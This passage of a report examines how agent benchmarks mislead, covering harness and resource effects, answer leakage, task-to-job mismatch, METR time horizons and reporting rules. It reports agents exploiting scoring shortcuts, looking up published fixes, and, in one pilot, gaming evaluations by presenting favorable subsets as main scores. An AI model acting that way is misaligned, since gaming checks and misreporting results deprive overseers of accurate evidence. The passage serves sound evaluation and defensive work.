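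Anthropic advises skepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. Terminal-Bench reports a larger lead on version 3.0, where Claude Fable 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 12.7 points, far more than resource limits are likely to explain.

Chance can be just as large a problem. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which attempt they used. Testers can reduce this variation by averaging more attempts, but averaging doesn't help with resource limits, because a memory limit that is too low affects every attempt.

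Time limits can also make scores depend on how fast the model's server responds. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because its models responded more slowly in heavy traffic, although it did not measure this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours for every task, and leading models now rarely run out of time. Its developers chose the other limits by Anthropic's method, running tasks with ample resources and then finding limits that did not affect the results.

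These generous limits make version 4.0 better for comparing what models can do, but less informative about how efficiently they do it. In its ranking run, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. An operator who plans to run agents in small, cheap sandboxes should test the agents in sandboxes of that size.

### The same model in another harness

Anthropic kept the harness fixed, but the harness varies in most public rankings. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 ranking, for example, includes two models that ran both in their maker's harness and in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's developers.

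| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% | 5.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | 2.7 points |

Results on the same page put either GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 ahead, depending on the harness. GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points when each model uses its maker's harness, and Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points when both use Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so neither lead is secure.

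A common harness makes the comparison fairer in one respect, since both models have the same tools and instructions. But it could suit one model better than the other, and people who use GPT-5.5 for coding may well use it in Codex. The common harness is more useful for studying the models, but someone choosing a product would learn more from results in the makers' harnesses.

Harnesses can affect token use much more than success rate. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically clear. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way with both models. OpenCode, for instance, often took idle turns until time ran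 out.

The best harness for one model may be a poor choice for another. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* covers 27,280 runs of 22 harnesses with five models, and each model had a different best-value harness. Switching from the cheapest harness to the most expensive multiplied the cost of a task by 1.8 to 5.0, depending on the model. A company therefore can't assume that the best model and the best harness, chosen separately, will work well together.

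### UniACE: one harness for several benchmarks

Each benchmark usually comes with its own prompts, tool formats and stopping rules, so a model that does well on one benchmark and badly on another may be reacting to the software around the tasks. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effect of this software from the effect of the tasks. It keeps only each benchmark's instructions, tools, environment and original rules for success. One shared harness supplies everything else, including the system prompt, the way the model calls tools and the handling of errors. Each task runs in its own sandbox, so changes made during one task cannot affect the next.

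The team moved seven benchmarks into this system and compared the results with the published scores. Some of them changed enormously:

| Benchmark | Model | Published score | Score in UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

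GPT-3.5 Turbo improved on the database tasks largely because UniACE uses structured tool calls. The original benchmark made models write their actions as text in a set format, and its software often couldn't read them. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo switched places in the ranking. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the required format.

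GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably not the better customer-service model. The reversal more likely shows that the shared harness suited GPT-4o badly, at least in this setting, since GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks rose from 35.2% to 44.0%. A shared harness can favor some models even though it gives every model the same conditions. The published scores may also differ from the new ones for other reasons, such as changes in the simulated customer.

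Keeping a benchmark's original rules for success also keeps their faults. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on τ-bench's airline tasks rose from 10.8% to 38.0%, exactly what an agent would score by doing nothing. The model averaged almost eight steps per task, but the score alone gives little evidence that it helped any customers.

For tasks that rely on live websites, UniACE has an optional offline mode in which agents search and read fixed copies of pages collected in advance. Two models tested months apart can therefore see the same evidence, and the second isn't penalized if a page has since disappeared. When the researchers ran the same tasks online and offline, the results differed substantially. They caution that the difference can't be attributed to changing websites alone, because the copies can also present information in another form. An agent working offline may also find nothing when it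 searches for something the researchers did not expect, even if the live web has the answer.

### Answers within the agent's reach

A sandbox can run without errors and still contain a shortcut to a high score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 36 tasks from AutoLab, a benchmark of long research and engineering jobs. They found ways to score well on 24 of them without the abilities those tasks were supposed to test.

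| Source of the shortcut | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The process that runs and scores the work | 11 |
| Information that should have stayed hidden from the agent | 8 |
| A publicly known answer | 4 |
| A predictable pattern in the task's data | 1 |
| No shortcut found | 12 |

The first two rows account for 19 of the 24 tasks. In one task, the agent had to train a small neural network, but the correct answers for the final test were in files the agent could read. In several speed tests, the program received the same input in every timed run, so it could in principle store its first answer and return it in later runs.

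The paper's abstract describes the 24 tasks as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", which is too broad. An exposure means that a shortcut existed, but in several cases the agent ignored it and did the work, for example by writing a real sorting program. The audit is better evidence about the benchmark's design than about how often agents cheat. Still, a benchmark shouldn't depend on agents ignoring shortcuts, since a more capable agent may find one that earlier agents missed.

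Shao and colleagues propose four main repairs:

- Keep the grader's files and the hidden test data out of the agent's container.
- Generate new, secret input for each timed run.
- Clear anything that a program stored during earlier runs.
- Check the complete output, since a partial check may accept an invalid result.

Terminal-Bench's separate verifier container is an example of the first repair. None of the four repairs would fix a verifier that tests for the wrong thing, which is the outcome-validity problem in τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified.

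Agents with internet access can also look up answers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, studied runs on SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from public software. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful repairs. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Both drops are larger than any effect Anthropic measured from memory limits.

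The results also show that an agent that copies an answer may be able to solve the task without it. If Opus 4.8 had failed every task whose fix it had retrieved, its score would have fallen to about 32%. The actual drop was smaller, and some of it may not be due to copying, because restricting the internet can also keep agents from documentation that a programmer would normally consult.

### When a test can reach real systems

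Poor isolation can also harm people outside the test. If testers tell an agent in a hacking test that all its targets are simulated, but mistakenly leave its sandbox connected to the internet, the agent could break into a real company's system while following its instructions. The test would also be less valid, because the agent would no longer be attacking the intended target. Testers therefore need to block the connection itself, since telling the agent that the targets are simulated protects no one if they are real.

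### Isolation and realism

The case against strict isolation is that agents at work have internet access, share machines and deal with websites that change. Looking up a known fix is also good programming practice. Terminal-Bench 3.0 therefore gave agents open internet access but told them not to look for solutions to the specific task, an instruction its developers call "surprisingly effective".

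Agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had open internet access, and some found solutions online. The leaderboard then began to require a full record of every successful attempt and to score attempts that used such solutions as zero. These rules keep the test realistic, but reviewers have to read the records and may struggle to tell whether a web page gave the agent general help or the answer.

Running each task alone leaves out another part of real work. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench, in which tasks arrive over time and the agent has to manage them on one machine with four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. They also ran each task separately for comparison. On the medium workloads of ten tasks, the results included:

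| Model and harness | Tasks run separately | Tasks sharing a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.3 in Claude Code | 74.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K3 in Kimi Code | 74.3% | 68.1% |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score equally well on separate tasks, but Kimi K3 completes far more when the tasks share a machine. The researchers attribute much of the loss in completed tasks to agents working on one task at a time while others waited. The typical run used less than 30% of processor capacity, so a shortage of processing power does not explain the loss. A benchmark that runs tasks separately cannot detect this weakness, even with carefully set memory limits.

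AOS-Bench also shows that a benchmark can be realistic without an open sandbox. The tasks share files, processors and memory, but the verifiers run only after the agent has stopped, and the agent never sees their results. UniACE makes a similar compromise by using saved web pages. Agents still have to search and read, but every model gets the same pages.

How much outside access a sandbox should allow depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of whether a model can repair code by itself should block access to the published fix, while a test of a coding assistant for everyday use should probably allow web searches, with that access noted in the results. Neither test needs to give the agent access to the grader's files. Hacking tests should use copies of targets on a closed network, because the risk to outsiders outweighs any gain in realism.

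## The public-sector audit: whether benchmark tasks match the work agents are given

A benchmark can run the whole agent loop in a sound sandbox and grade it correctly, but still test tasks unlike the work the agent will be given. A council that wants an agent to process housing-benefit claims will learn little from the agent's score on software repairs. In January 2026, Rystrøm and colleagues reported that they had searched more than 1,300 papers for benchmarks that could guide government bodies in adopting agents, and found none that met all of their criteria.

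### What the audit looked for

The researchers started from seven widely cited theories of automation, bureaucracy and technology adoption, all already used in research on AI in government. From these they derived requirements for a benchmark's tasks and for the measures it reports.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based | Tasks that depend on one another, like the steps of a job | Security testing in five linked stages |
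| Realistic | Real tasks with real data | Scientific data analysis that experts checked |
| Public-sector-specific | Work that government does, or work under the same rules | Judicial decisions |
| Cost | A measure of what the agent costs to run | – |
| Fairness | A comparison between groups of people | Performance in 11 languages |

In the paper, a benchmark is realistic if each task resembles real work and the whole set contains different kinds of work in realistic proportions. Officials spend only a small part of their time on discretionary decisions and much more on administration and coordination. Studies of failed government algorithms, such as the one in the Dutch benefits scandal, often trace the failure to a focus on the decision at the expense of the steps around it.

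The screening covered only the first part. Its questions were about whether the tasks are realistic and the data real, but not whether common jobs appear more often than rare ones. A benchmark made up entirely of difficult appeals could therefore count as realistic, even though most claims are routine.

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that a benchmark is more informative the more criteria it meets. But the number of criteria met is a poor guide, because some gaps are much easier to fill than others. The council could measure cost by running the benchmark itself, and could often test fairness by changing the claimants' names, but it could not use a benchmark of software repairs to test how an agent handles benefit claims. A benchmark that used real claims but omitted cost would therefore be far more useful to the council than one that reported cost and fairness for unrelated tasks.

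### What the screening found, and how reliable it is

The team searched a preprint archive and the proceedings of major AI conferences for papers containing the words "LLM", "benchmark" and "agent". They used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to screen out papers that did not introduce a benchmark or did not concern agents. They then used a model to label the rest against each criterion.

Fairness was the rarest measure, appearing in 1.9% of papers. Cost appeared in 20.7%. Only one paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither. Only eight benchmarks were both process-based and specific to the public sector.

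To check the model's labels, the researchers labeled 54 papers by hand, two people to a paper. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Criterion | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and model | "Yes" from people | "Yes" from model |
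|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | 0.63 | 0.29 | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Realistic | 0.73 | 0.58 | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Public-sector-specific | 0.73 | 0.79 | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Cost | 0.64 | 1.00 | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Fairness | 0.48 | 0.79 | 8.8% | 9.1% |

The "yes" rates appear to describe the hand-labeled sample, which the team selected to cover every type of paper, so they are not estimates for the whole literature. All five of the model's rates are multiples of 1/33, so they probably come from 33 papers. If so, the perfect agreement on cost is based on two papers that report it.

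The process-based label is the least reliable. The model applied it about three times as often as people did, so the true number of process-based government benchmarks may be lower than eight. The published prompt for judging tasks also describes the input as a title and abstract, although the team had downloaded the full papers. An abstract may not explain where the tasks came from.

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that their main conclusion is safe because the model's ratings were generally more lenient than people's. That holds for process and realism, but the model's ratings were stricter on public-sector work, so it could have missed some suitable benchmarks. The conclusion is probably still right, because only one paper, on web agents in several languages, reported both cost and fairness. No other paper could have met every criterion unless the model missed one of those measures.

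The lack of a benchmark that meets all five criteria is also unsurprising. If cost and fairness reporting were unrelated, only about 0.4% of papers would include both, even before applying the other three criteria. The shortage of government tasks matters more to a public body.

### Which occupations the tasks come from

The mismatch extends well beyond government. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 agent benchmarks with the American labor market. They included only benchmarks with an interactive environment and used GPT-5 to match a sample of 10,288 tasks to jobs and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. Human checkers agreed with about nine in ten of the matches they reviewed.

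Most of the tasks involved programming or mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Other fields that work mainly on computers received very little attention:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues also report coverage, the share of categories that contain at least one matching task. Their percentages correspond to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 skills. The original SWE-bench covers three job families and seven skills, while GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks, covers 11 and 24. Because a single legal task counts as covering the whole legal family, a set of tasks can have high coverage even if most of them fall into a few categories.

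Coverage also depends on the rules for matching benchmarks to activities. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) sorted 452 benchmarks for language models into the same 41 O\*NET activities and found only 24 covered, despite including ten times as many benchmarks. Even 24 may be too high. Nine of the 21 benchmarks the paper counts under "Assisting and Caring for Others" are versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and answering exam questions about medicine is a small part of caring for a patient.

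Employment figures show what people do for a living, which may differ from what they ask agents to do. If most requests to agents concern software, a benchmark with mostly software tasks could match current use well. Logs of requests would be a better measure of current use. Wang and colleagues cite a study of millions of conversations with Claude, but compare the benchmarks with employment and wages. Logs are also biased, because people learn not to ask for things that agents do badly. A company planning to use agents in a new department may therefore need to examine that department's work as well as the company's existing logs.

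An operator can adjust for a skewed mix of tasks if the benchmark reports results for each type. If type $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the operator's work, and the agent succeeds on a share $s_i$ of those tasks, its expected success rate is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Suppose an agent solves 80% of coding tasks and 40% of administrative ones. On a benchmark with nine coding tasks for every administrative one, it scores 76%. In an office where four fifths of the work is administrative and the rest is coding, the same agent would succeed 48% of the time. Reweighting the scores this way assumes that the benchmark's tasks of each type resemble the office's, and it gives no result for types of task the benchmark leaves out.

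### What coding benchmarks record about their tasks

Even within programming, benchmarks often omit the information this adjustment needs. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined nine benchmarks that AI companies used in their reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Two lacked enough public information for this part of the study. Of the other seven, six recorded the software project behind each task, four recorded the programming language and two recorded difficulty. Each also used its own task categories.

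If a benchmark doesn't label a task's programming language, a company that writes mostly C++ could work it out from the project. Missing difficulty ratings are harder to reconstruct, and incompatible categories make it hard to combine results from several benchmarks.

Berndt and colleagues found that, of the eight benchmarks with enough documentation to assess, only two have documentation that explicitly states which ability they measure. For the rest, one researcher inferred the ability from the tasks. Seven of the eight used pass rates as a main measure, and some also scored code quality. The team points out that writing code that passes tests is little evidence that an agent can understand a customer's requirements, design a large system or review someone else's work.

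The study is preliminary and does not establish that any of these benchmarks is invalid. SWE-Atlas shows that wider coverage is possible, with 124 questions about existing code, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 tasks that reorganize code.

### Four ways to build a task

Designers can invent tasks, adapt real requests, simulate a workplace or start from professionals' files. Each method leaves something out.

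| Method | Example | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Expert design | DeepSWE, 113 original coding tasks | How often such work occurs |
| Converted requests | SWE-bench Multilingual, 300 reported software problems with accepted fixes | Requests that nobody resolved, and context outside the record |
| Simulated workplace | τ-bench's airline and shop | The unplanned behavior of real people and systems |
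| Professional files | GDPval | The discussion behind the files, and work too confidential to release |

With **expert design**, a benefits specialist might write a claim from someone with three part-time jobs. The claim would be new to every model, so an agent could not pass by remembering the answer. But specialists tend to choose cases they find interesting, so the set would not show how many ordinary claims the agent could handle.

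Converting past requests into benchmark tasks could produce a more typical set. The council could remove names from last year's claims and compare the agent's decisions with those of its officials. The claims would leave out people who gave up before finishing the form, and the comparison might penalize an agent for correcting an official's mistake. SWE-bench has similar limitations because it includes only problems that programmers have already fixed, and some of its tests are too strict.

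A **simulated workplace** lets the agent act without affecting anyone's benefits. A simulated claimant might provide a missing payslip as soon as the agent asks, but a real one might send the wrong month's payslip or stop replying. Tabassi and colleagues describe current simulations of people as poor proxies and call for trials with real users.

Files from professional work contain awkward spreadsheets and inconsistent forms that a benchmark designer might not think to invent. But if the designer gives the agent only the relevant files, the agent doesn't have to find them. Privacy rules may also exclude the most sensitive cases, which could be the ones where mistakes do the most harm.

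Some designers use models to write tasks. For instance, a GPT-5 pipeline produced the 100 website specifications in Vibe Code Bench, and people then reviewed and refined them. This is cheaper, but Wang and colleagues found that many automatically generated tasks captured only simple fragments of real work. The tasks in ColBench, one of their examples, together touch 10 of the 23 job families, but each task is narrow.

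Whatever the method, designers usually need a task with a clear beginning and end. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for digital work, describes two conditions of real work that such tasks can leave out. **Openness** is the extent to which the agent must discover the relevant information and rules for itself. **Persistence** is the extent to which a responsibility continues after the agent delivers a result. For example, a benefit claim can reopen when the claimant's income changes or someone appeals, and a benchmark that ends with the first decision omits that later work.

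Combining methods can reduce these losses. The council could take a random sample of requests to get the proportions right, then ask specialists to rebuild them in a sandbox with the missing documents and later events. The council would still need to add extra examples of rare but serious cases and report their score separately, so that they did not distort the estimate for ordinary work.

### METR's time horizons and their scope

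METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, publishes one of the most widely shared measures of what agents can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. A simple version of the calculation is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours.

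A benchmark measures only the kinds of tasks it includes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. Neither figure shows that an agent can take over any job that would take a person 27 hours. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

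Benchmarks with checkable answers may show faster progress than models are making on other work. Developers can grade such answers automatically too, and use the results to reward models during training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. METR's update also includes less checkable tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

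Long tasks are also expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Most tasks used for METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This left later estimates very uncertain. For example, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR's Cotra (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

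The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times moved the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But equal steps along a steady trend are not always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes as the time people need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

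### When a narrow test can predict wider performance

A benchmark can predict how well an agent will do a job without resembling that job. Planning, following instructions and recovering from errors are useful in both programming and benefits administration. Agents can also write software to do other work, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If coding scores reliably predicted how well agents handle benefit claims, the council could use them and save the cost of building its own test.

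Correlation across many models is weak evidence of this, because newer models tend to improve at almost everything. In the invented results below, the coding score seems to be an excellent guide to success on claims:

| Model | Coding score | Success on claims |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 30% | 40% |
| 2025 model | 50% | 60% |
| 2026 model A | 80% | 82% |
| 2026 model B | 84% | 76% |
| 2026 model C | 88% | 79% |

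The correlation is 0.97 across all five models but −0.5 across the three current ones, which the council would choose between. Of those three, the model with the lowest coding score handles claims best. Three models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the example shows how general progress can produce a high correlation even when a benchmark can't separate current products.

A narrow test may also predict whether agents are improving but not how capable they are. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance on METR's tasks rose too, but a 27-hour horizon on those tasks was a very poor guide to the length of job to give an agent.

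Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap at an 80% success rate as a factor of 33 for OpenAI's internal work and 41 for Google's. Those ratios use horizons estimated from an index of general benchmark scores, so they do not compare the same models directly on both sets of tasks. The companies' tasks and ways of judging success also differ from METR's. The figures are good reason to doubt that benchmark hours convert directly to workplace hours, but they do not provide a reliable correction factor.

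Better evidence would come from testing the same agents, with the same harnesses, on the benchmark and on a random sample of real jobs. People who normally judge that work should grade it without knowing which agent did it. The researchers should then settle on a rule for predicting job success from benchmark scores and test it, without changing it, on new agents and preferably in another workplace. The benchmark would need to predict success more accurately than a simple measure such as the model's release date. Meta did a similar check when it compared its server benchmarks with the performance of its real services.

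The council could get much of this evidence from a pilot in which several agents process copies of recent claims while officials continue to make the actual decisions. If agents with higher scores on the coding benchmark made fewer mistakes, the council could use the benchmark to shortlist later models. It would need to repeat the comparison from time to time, since developers may train models to do better on a popular benchmark without making them better at handling claims.

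## How to report a test that covers part of an agent workload

The table below shows which parts of an agent's workload each test runs. A live part runs during the test and can respond to what happens. A replayed part follows a recording, and a simulated part is a substitute, such as a timed delay in place of a tool. "Not stated" means that published accounts of Arm's method don't include this information.

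| Test | Inference | Tool use | Sandbox | Content feedback | Timing feedback | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU 2026 | Absent | Simulated, by programs with fixed inputs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AMD's suite | Absent from published results | Replayed commands, simulated database traffic | Absent | Absent | Live, but with no waits for a model | Absent |
| Arm's method | Not stated | Simulated in component tests, not stated for whole tasks | Live | Not stated | Not stated | Absent from published results |
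| AgentX | Live | Replayed, as pauses | Absent | Absent | Live | Absent |
| AA-AgentPerf | Live | Simulated, as delays | Absent | Absent | Live | Absent |
| τ-bench | Live | Live | Simulated company | Live | Live, but unscored | Live |
| SWE-bench Verified | Live | Live | Live | Live | Live, but unscored | Live |
| Terminal-Bench | Live | Live | Live | Live | Live, scored only through time limits | Live |

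The tests that clearly include content feedback are also the ones that measure task success, because replaying a recorded session on another machine cannot change whether it succeeded.

The three task benchmarks are less complete than they look, because they barely measure speed and the table has no column for kinds of task. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is live throughout but covers only repairs to Python projects. Caban cites a study in which agents' success on τ-bench's retail tasks changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

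An operator could fill every column by using AMD's suite, AgentX and Terminal-Bench together, but couldn't combine their scores into the time or cost of finishing one job, because the three tests involve different jobs and models. MLPerf comes closer by adding accuracy runs on SWE-bench Verified, but keeps them separate from its speed test.

### What a report should state

No single set of rules covers partial tests of agent workloads, but existing rules supply most of what a report needs. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues has 13 reporting items written for benchmarks with live agents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, introduces draft guidance released in January 2026. The guidance covers both language models and agents and has a section on analyzing and reporting results.

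*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice from government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. It formally excludes agent evaluations but says that its practices apply to many of them. SPEC's rules, which are for processor tests, are the strictest about disclosure.

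| What to state | Existing rule |
|---|---|
| Target workload | Define what the test measures before running it (International Network) |
| System under test | Give enough detail for others to reproduce the result (SPEC) |
| Parts covered and omitted | Specify the scope and acknowledge what it excludes (International Network) |
| Source of tasks or traces | Release the data and guard against models having seen it (Zhu and colleagues) |
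| Weights | Measure sub-components separately (International Network) |
| Limits on time and resources | Disclose every setting that differs from the default (SPEC) |
| Variation between runs | Report statistical significance (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Failed runs | Require every run to produce valid output (SPEC) |
| Funding | Name the sponsor and the tester (SPEC) |
| Claims the result does not support | Explain how to interpret results despite known flaws (Zhu and colleagues) |

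**The target workload** determines what evidence a report needs. The International Network asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark directly measures what interests them, is conceptually related to it, or predicts a later outcome. SWE-bench Verified directly measures whether an agent can repair a certain set of problems, so the main question is how well those problems cover the reader's own. AMD uses TPCx-AI for an agent's planning, but the benchmark is at best conceptually related to that planning, and AMD would need to explain the connection. A vendor that offers a replay of tool commands as a buying guide is predicting how processors will perform with real agents, and only a comparison with real agents can support that prediction.

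**The system under test** includes settings that seem irrelevant but can change a score. SPEC gives the invented example of a tester who finds that installing an operating system's manual pages also installs two dozen software packages, each using 2% of a processor. The tester may leave them out but must disclose this. Agent tests have many such settings, including the memory limit behind Anthropic's 6-point difference on Terminal-Bench. A report should therefore give the model, harness and task versions, the sandbox host and its limits, and, for a speed test, the hardware and server software.

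A report can state a test's limits briefly. In *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents try to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. The paper states in one sentence that each run had eight H200 GPUs, 12 hours and no human help beyond starting it, stopping it and collecting the results.

**The source of tasks** involves a conflict between openness and secrecy, because models may train on published tasks. SWE-Lancer and BIRD met both of the checklist's criteria by publishing data and keeping a private test set. Tests that reuse another benchmark should also name it. TPC requires such work to put "Derived from" before the name of any TPC benchmark. SPEC requires anyone who publishes a result from a retired SPEC CPU suite to disclose that the suite is retired. A similar note beside SWE-bench Verified scores would tell readers that OpenAI no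 longer reports them.

Weights matter less if readers can replace them, so a report should give each component's result, as AMD did for its five tiers, and explain the weights. SPEC has a comparable rule for tuning. Its "peak" scores allow different compiler settings for each program, while its "base" scores require common settings. Testers who publish a peak score must also provide the base score, at least on request. An agent developer could likewise publish the score from a specially tuned harness next to the score from a standard one.

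### Runs that vary and runs that fail

Zhu and colleagues found that none of the ten benchmarks they assessed met every reporting item, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. SWE-Lancer, BIRD, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified lacked any measure of statistical significance, so readers of their original results could not tell whether a two-point lead was more than chance.

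Zhong and colleagues reported average improvements of 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for Codex with GPT-5.4. They do not treat these averages as a ranking because long runs vary so much, a limit that is easy to state in a report. A tester who wants to rank agents needs repeated runs and a margin of error. In AI 800-3, NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models, which can separate differences in task difficulty from other variation. NIST demonstrates the method with 22 AI models on three sets of questions, so testers would have to adapt it to long agent tasks.

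A SPEC CPU run is invalid if a program produces the wrong output, but an agent's wrong output may be what the test is meant to detect. The report therefore has to separate the agent's failures from those of the test equipment.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 60 succeed, 34 fail and 6 end when the sandbox crashes. Its success rate is 60% if crashes count as failures, and 63.8% if the tester leaves them out. Either figure is defensible, but a reader can't compare two agents unless the testers used the same rule. The tester should also check why the crashes happened, since the agent may have caused them by using too much memory.

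Repeating failed runs can hide an agent's weakness. Zhong and colleagues asked agents to save their best model, and repeated the whole 12-hour run whenever an agent left nothing to test. They disclose this rule, and it makes sense for a study of how far agents can improve scientific models. But a laboratory planning to leave an agent unattended overnight would also want to know how many runs the researchers repeated.

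Agents may report selectively too. In a pilot for the same study, agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. One method was to test a model on a favorable part of the data and present the result as the main score. For the main experiment, the researchers hid the test data, had a separate agent calculate the scores and had another inspect the runs. They found no cheating in that experiment.

Checking whether a shortcut affected an agent's score depends on good records. Shao and colleagues keep the task's rules, the agent's actions, the work it submitted and the grader's output, which together let another researcher do the check. If the agent also attempts the task with the shortcut blocked, the difference between the two scores measures the shortcut's effect.

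### Sponsors, reviewers and baselines

SPEC requires a published result to name both the test's sponsor and the organization that ran it. Naming both in Arm's comparison would have cleared up much of the confusion over Signal65's role, including its role in the per-rack figures.

The committee behind SPEC CPU includes AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA, according to SPEC (2026), so companies that sell the processors help write the rules. This is a conflict of interest, but each company also has a reason to expose its rivals' tricks. Any SPEC member can request the full data file behind a public result, and the tester has ten working days to supply it. In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000, and the file shows that it used 50 chips. A competitor can then point out that its own machine scores 999 with 25 chips.

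Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a result counts as unverified if the company has not submitted it for MLPerf review. Agent benchmarks could use the same label to distinguish a developer's own score from one that the benchmark's maintainers have checked.

The checklist also calls for two kinds of baseline, one from people or another non-AI method and one from a trivial agent. A trivial baseline takes little effort to run, and on τ-bench it would have shown from the start that an agent that does nothing gets a high score.

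AgentX states that it can't show whether a model wrote correct code, which is a good example of naming a claim that a test doesn't support. Where such a caveat appears also matters. SPEC requires "est." or "estimated" next to every estimated score and specifically rejects a footnote at the bottom of the page. A report on a component proxy should likewise put the words "no agent ran" next to the score.

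### From faster tools to a faster task

A report on a processor can use Amdahl's law, introduced earlier, to convert a tool speedup into an estimate for the whole task. With $p$ as the tools' share of the time and $s$ as their speedup, the whole task runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

The two shares below give very different results for a processor that runs tools twice as fast. The first is the often-quoted maximum from the Georgia Tech and Intel study, and the second is close to the highest share that Yuan and colleagues measured for Claude Code.

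| Tools' share of time | Calculation | Whole-task speedup | New time for a 10-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.6% | 1 / (0.094 + 0.453) | 1.83 | 5 minutes 28 seconds |
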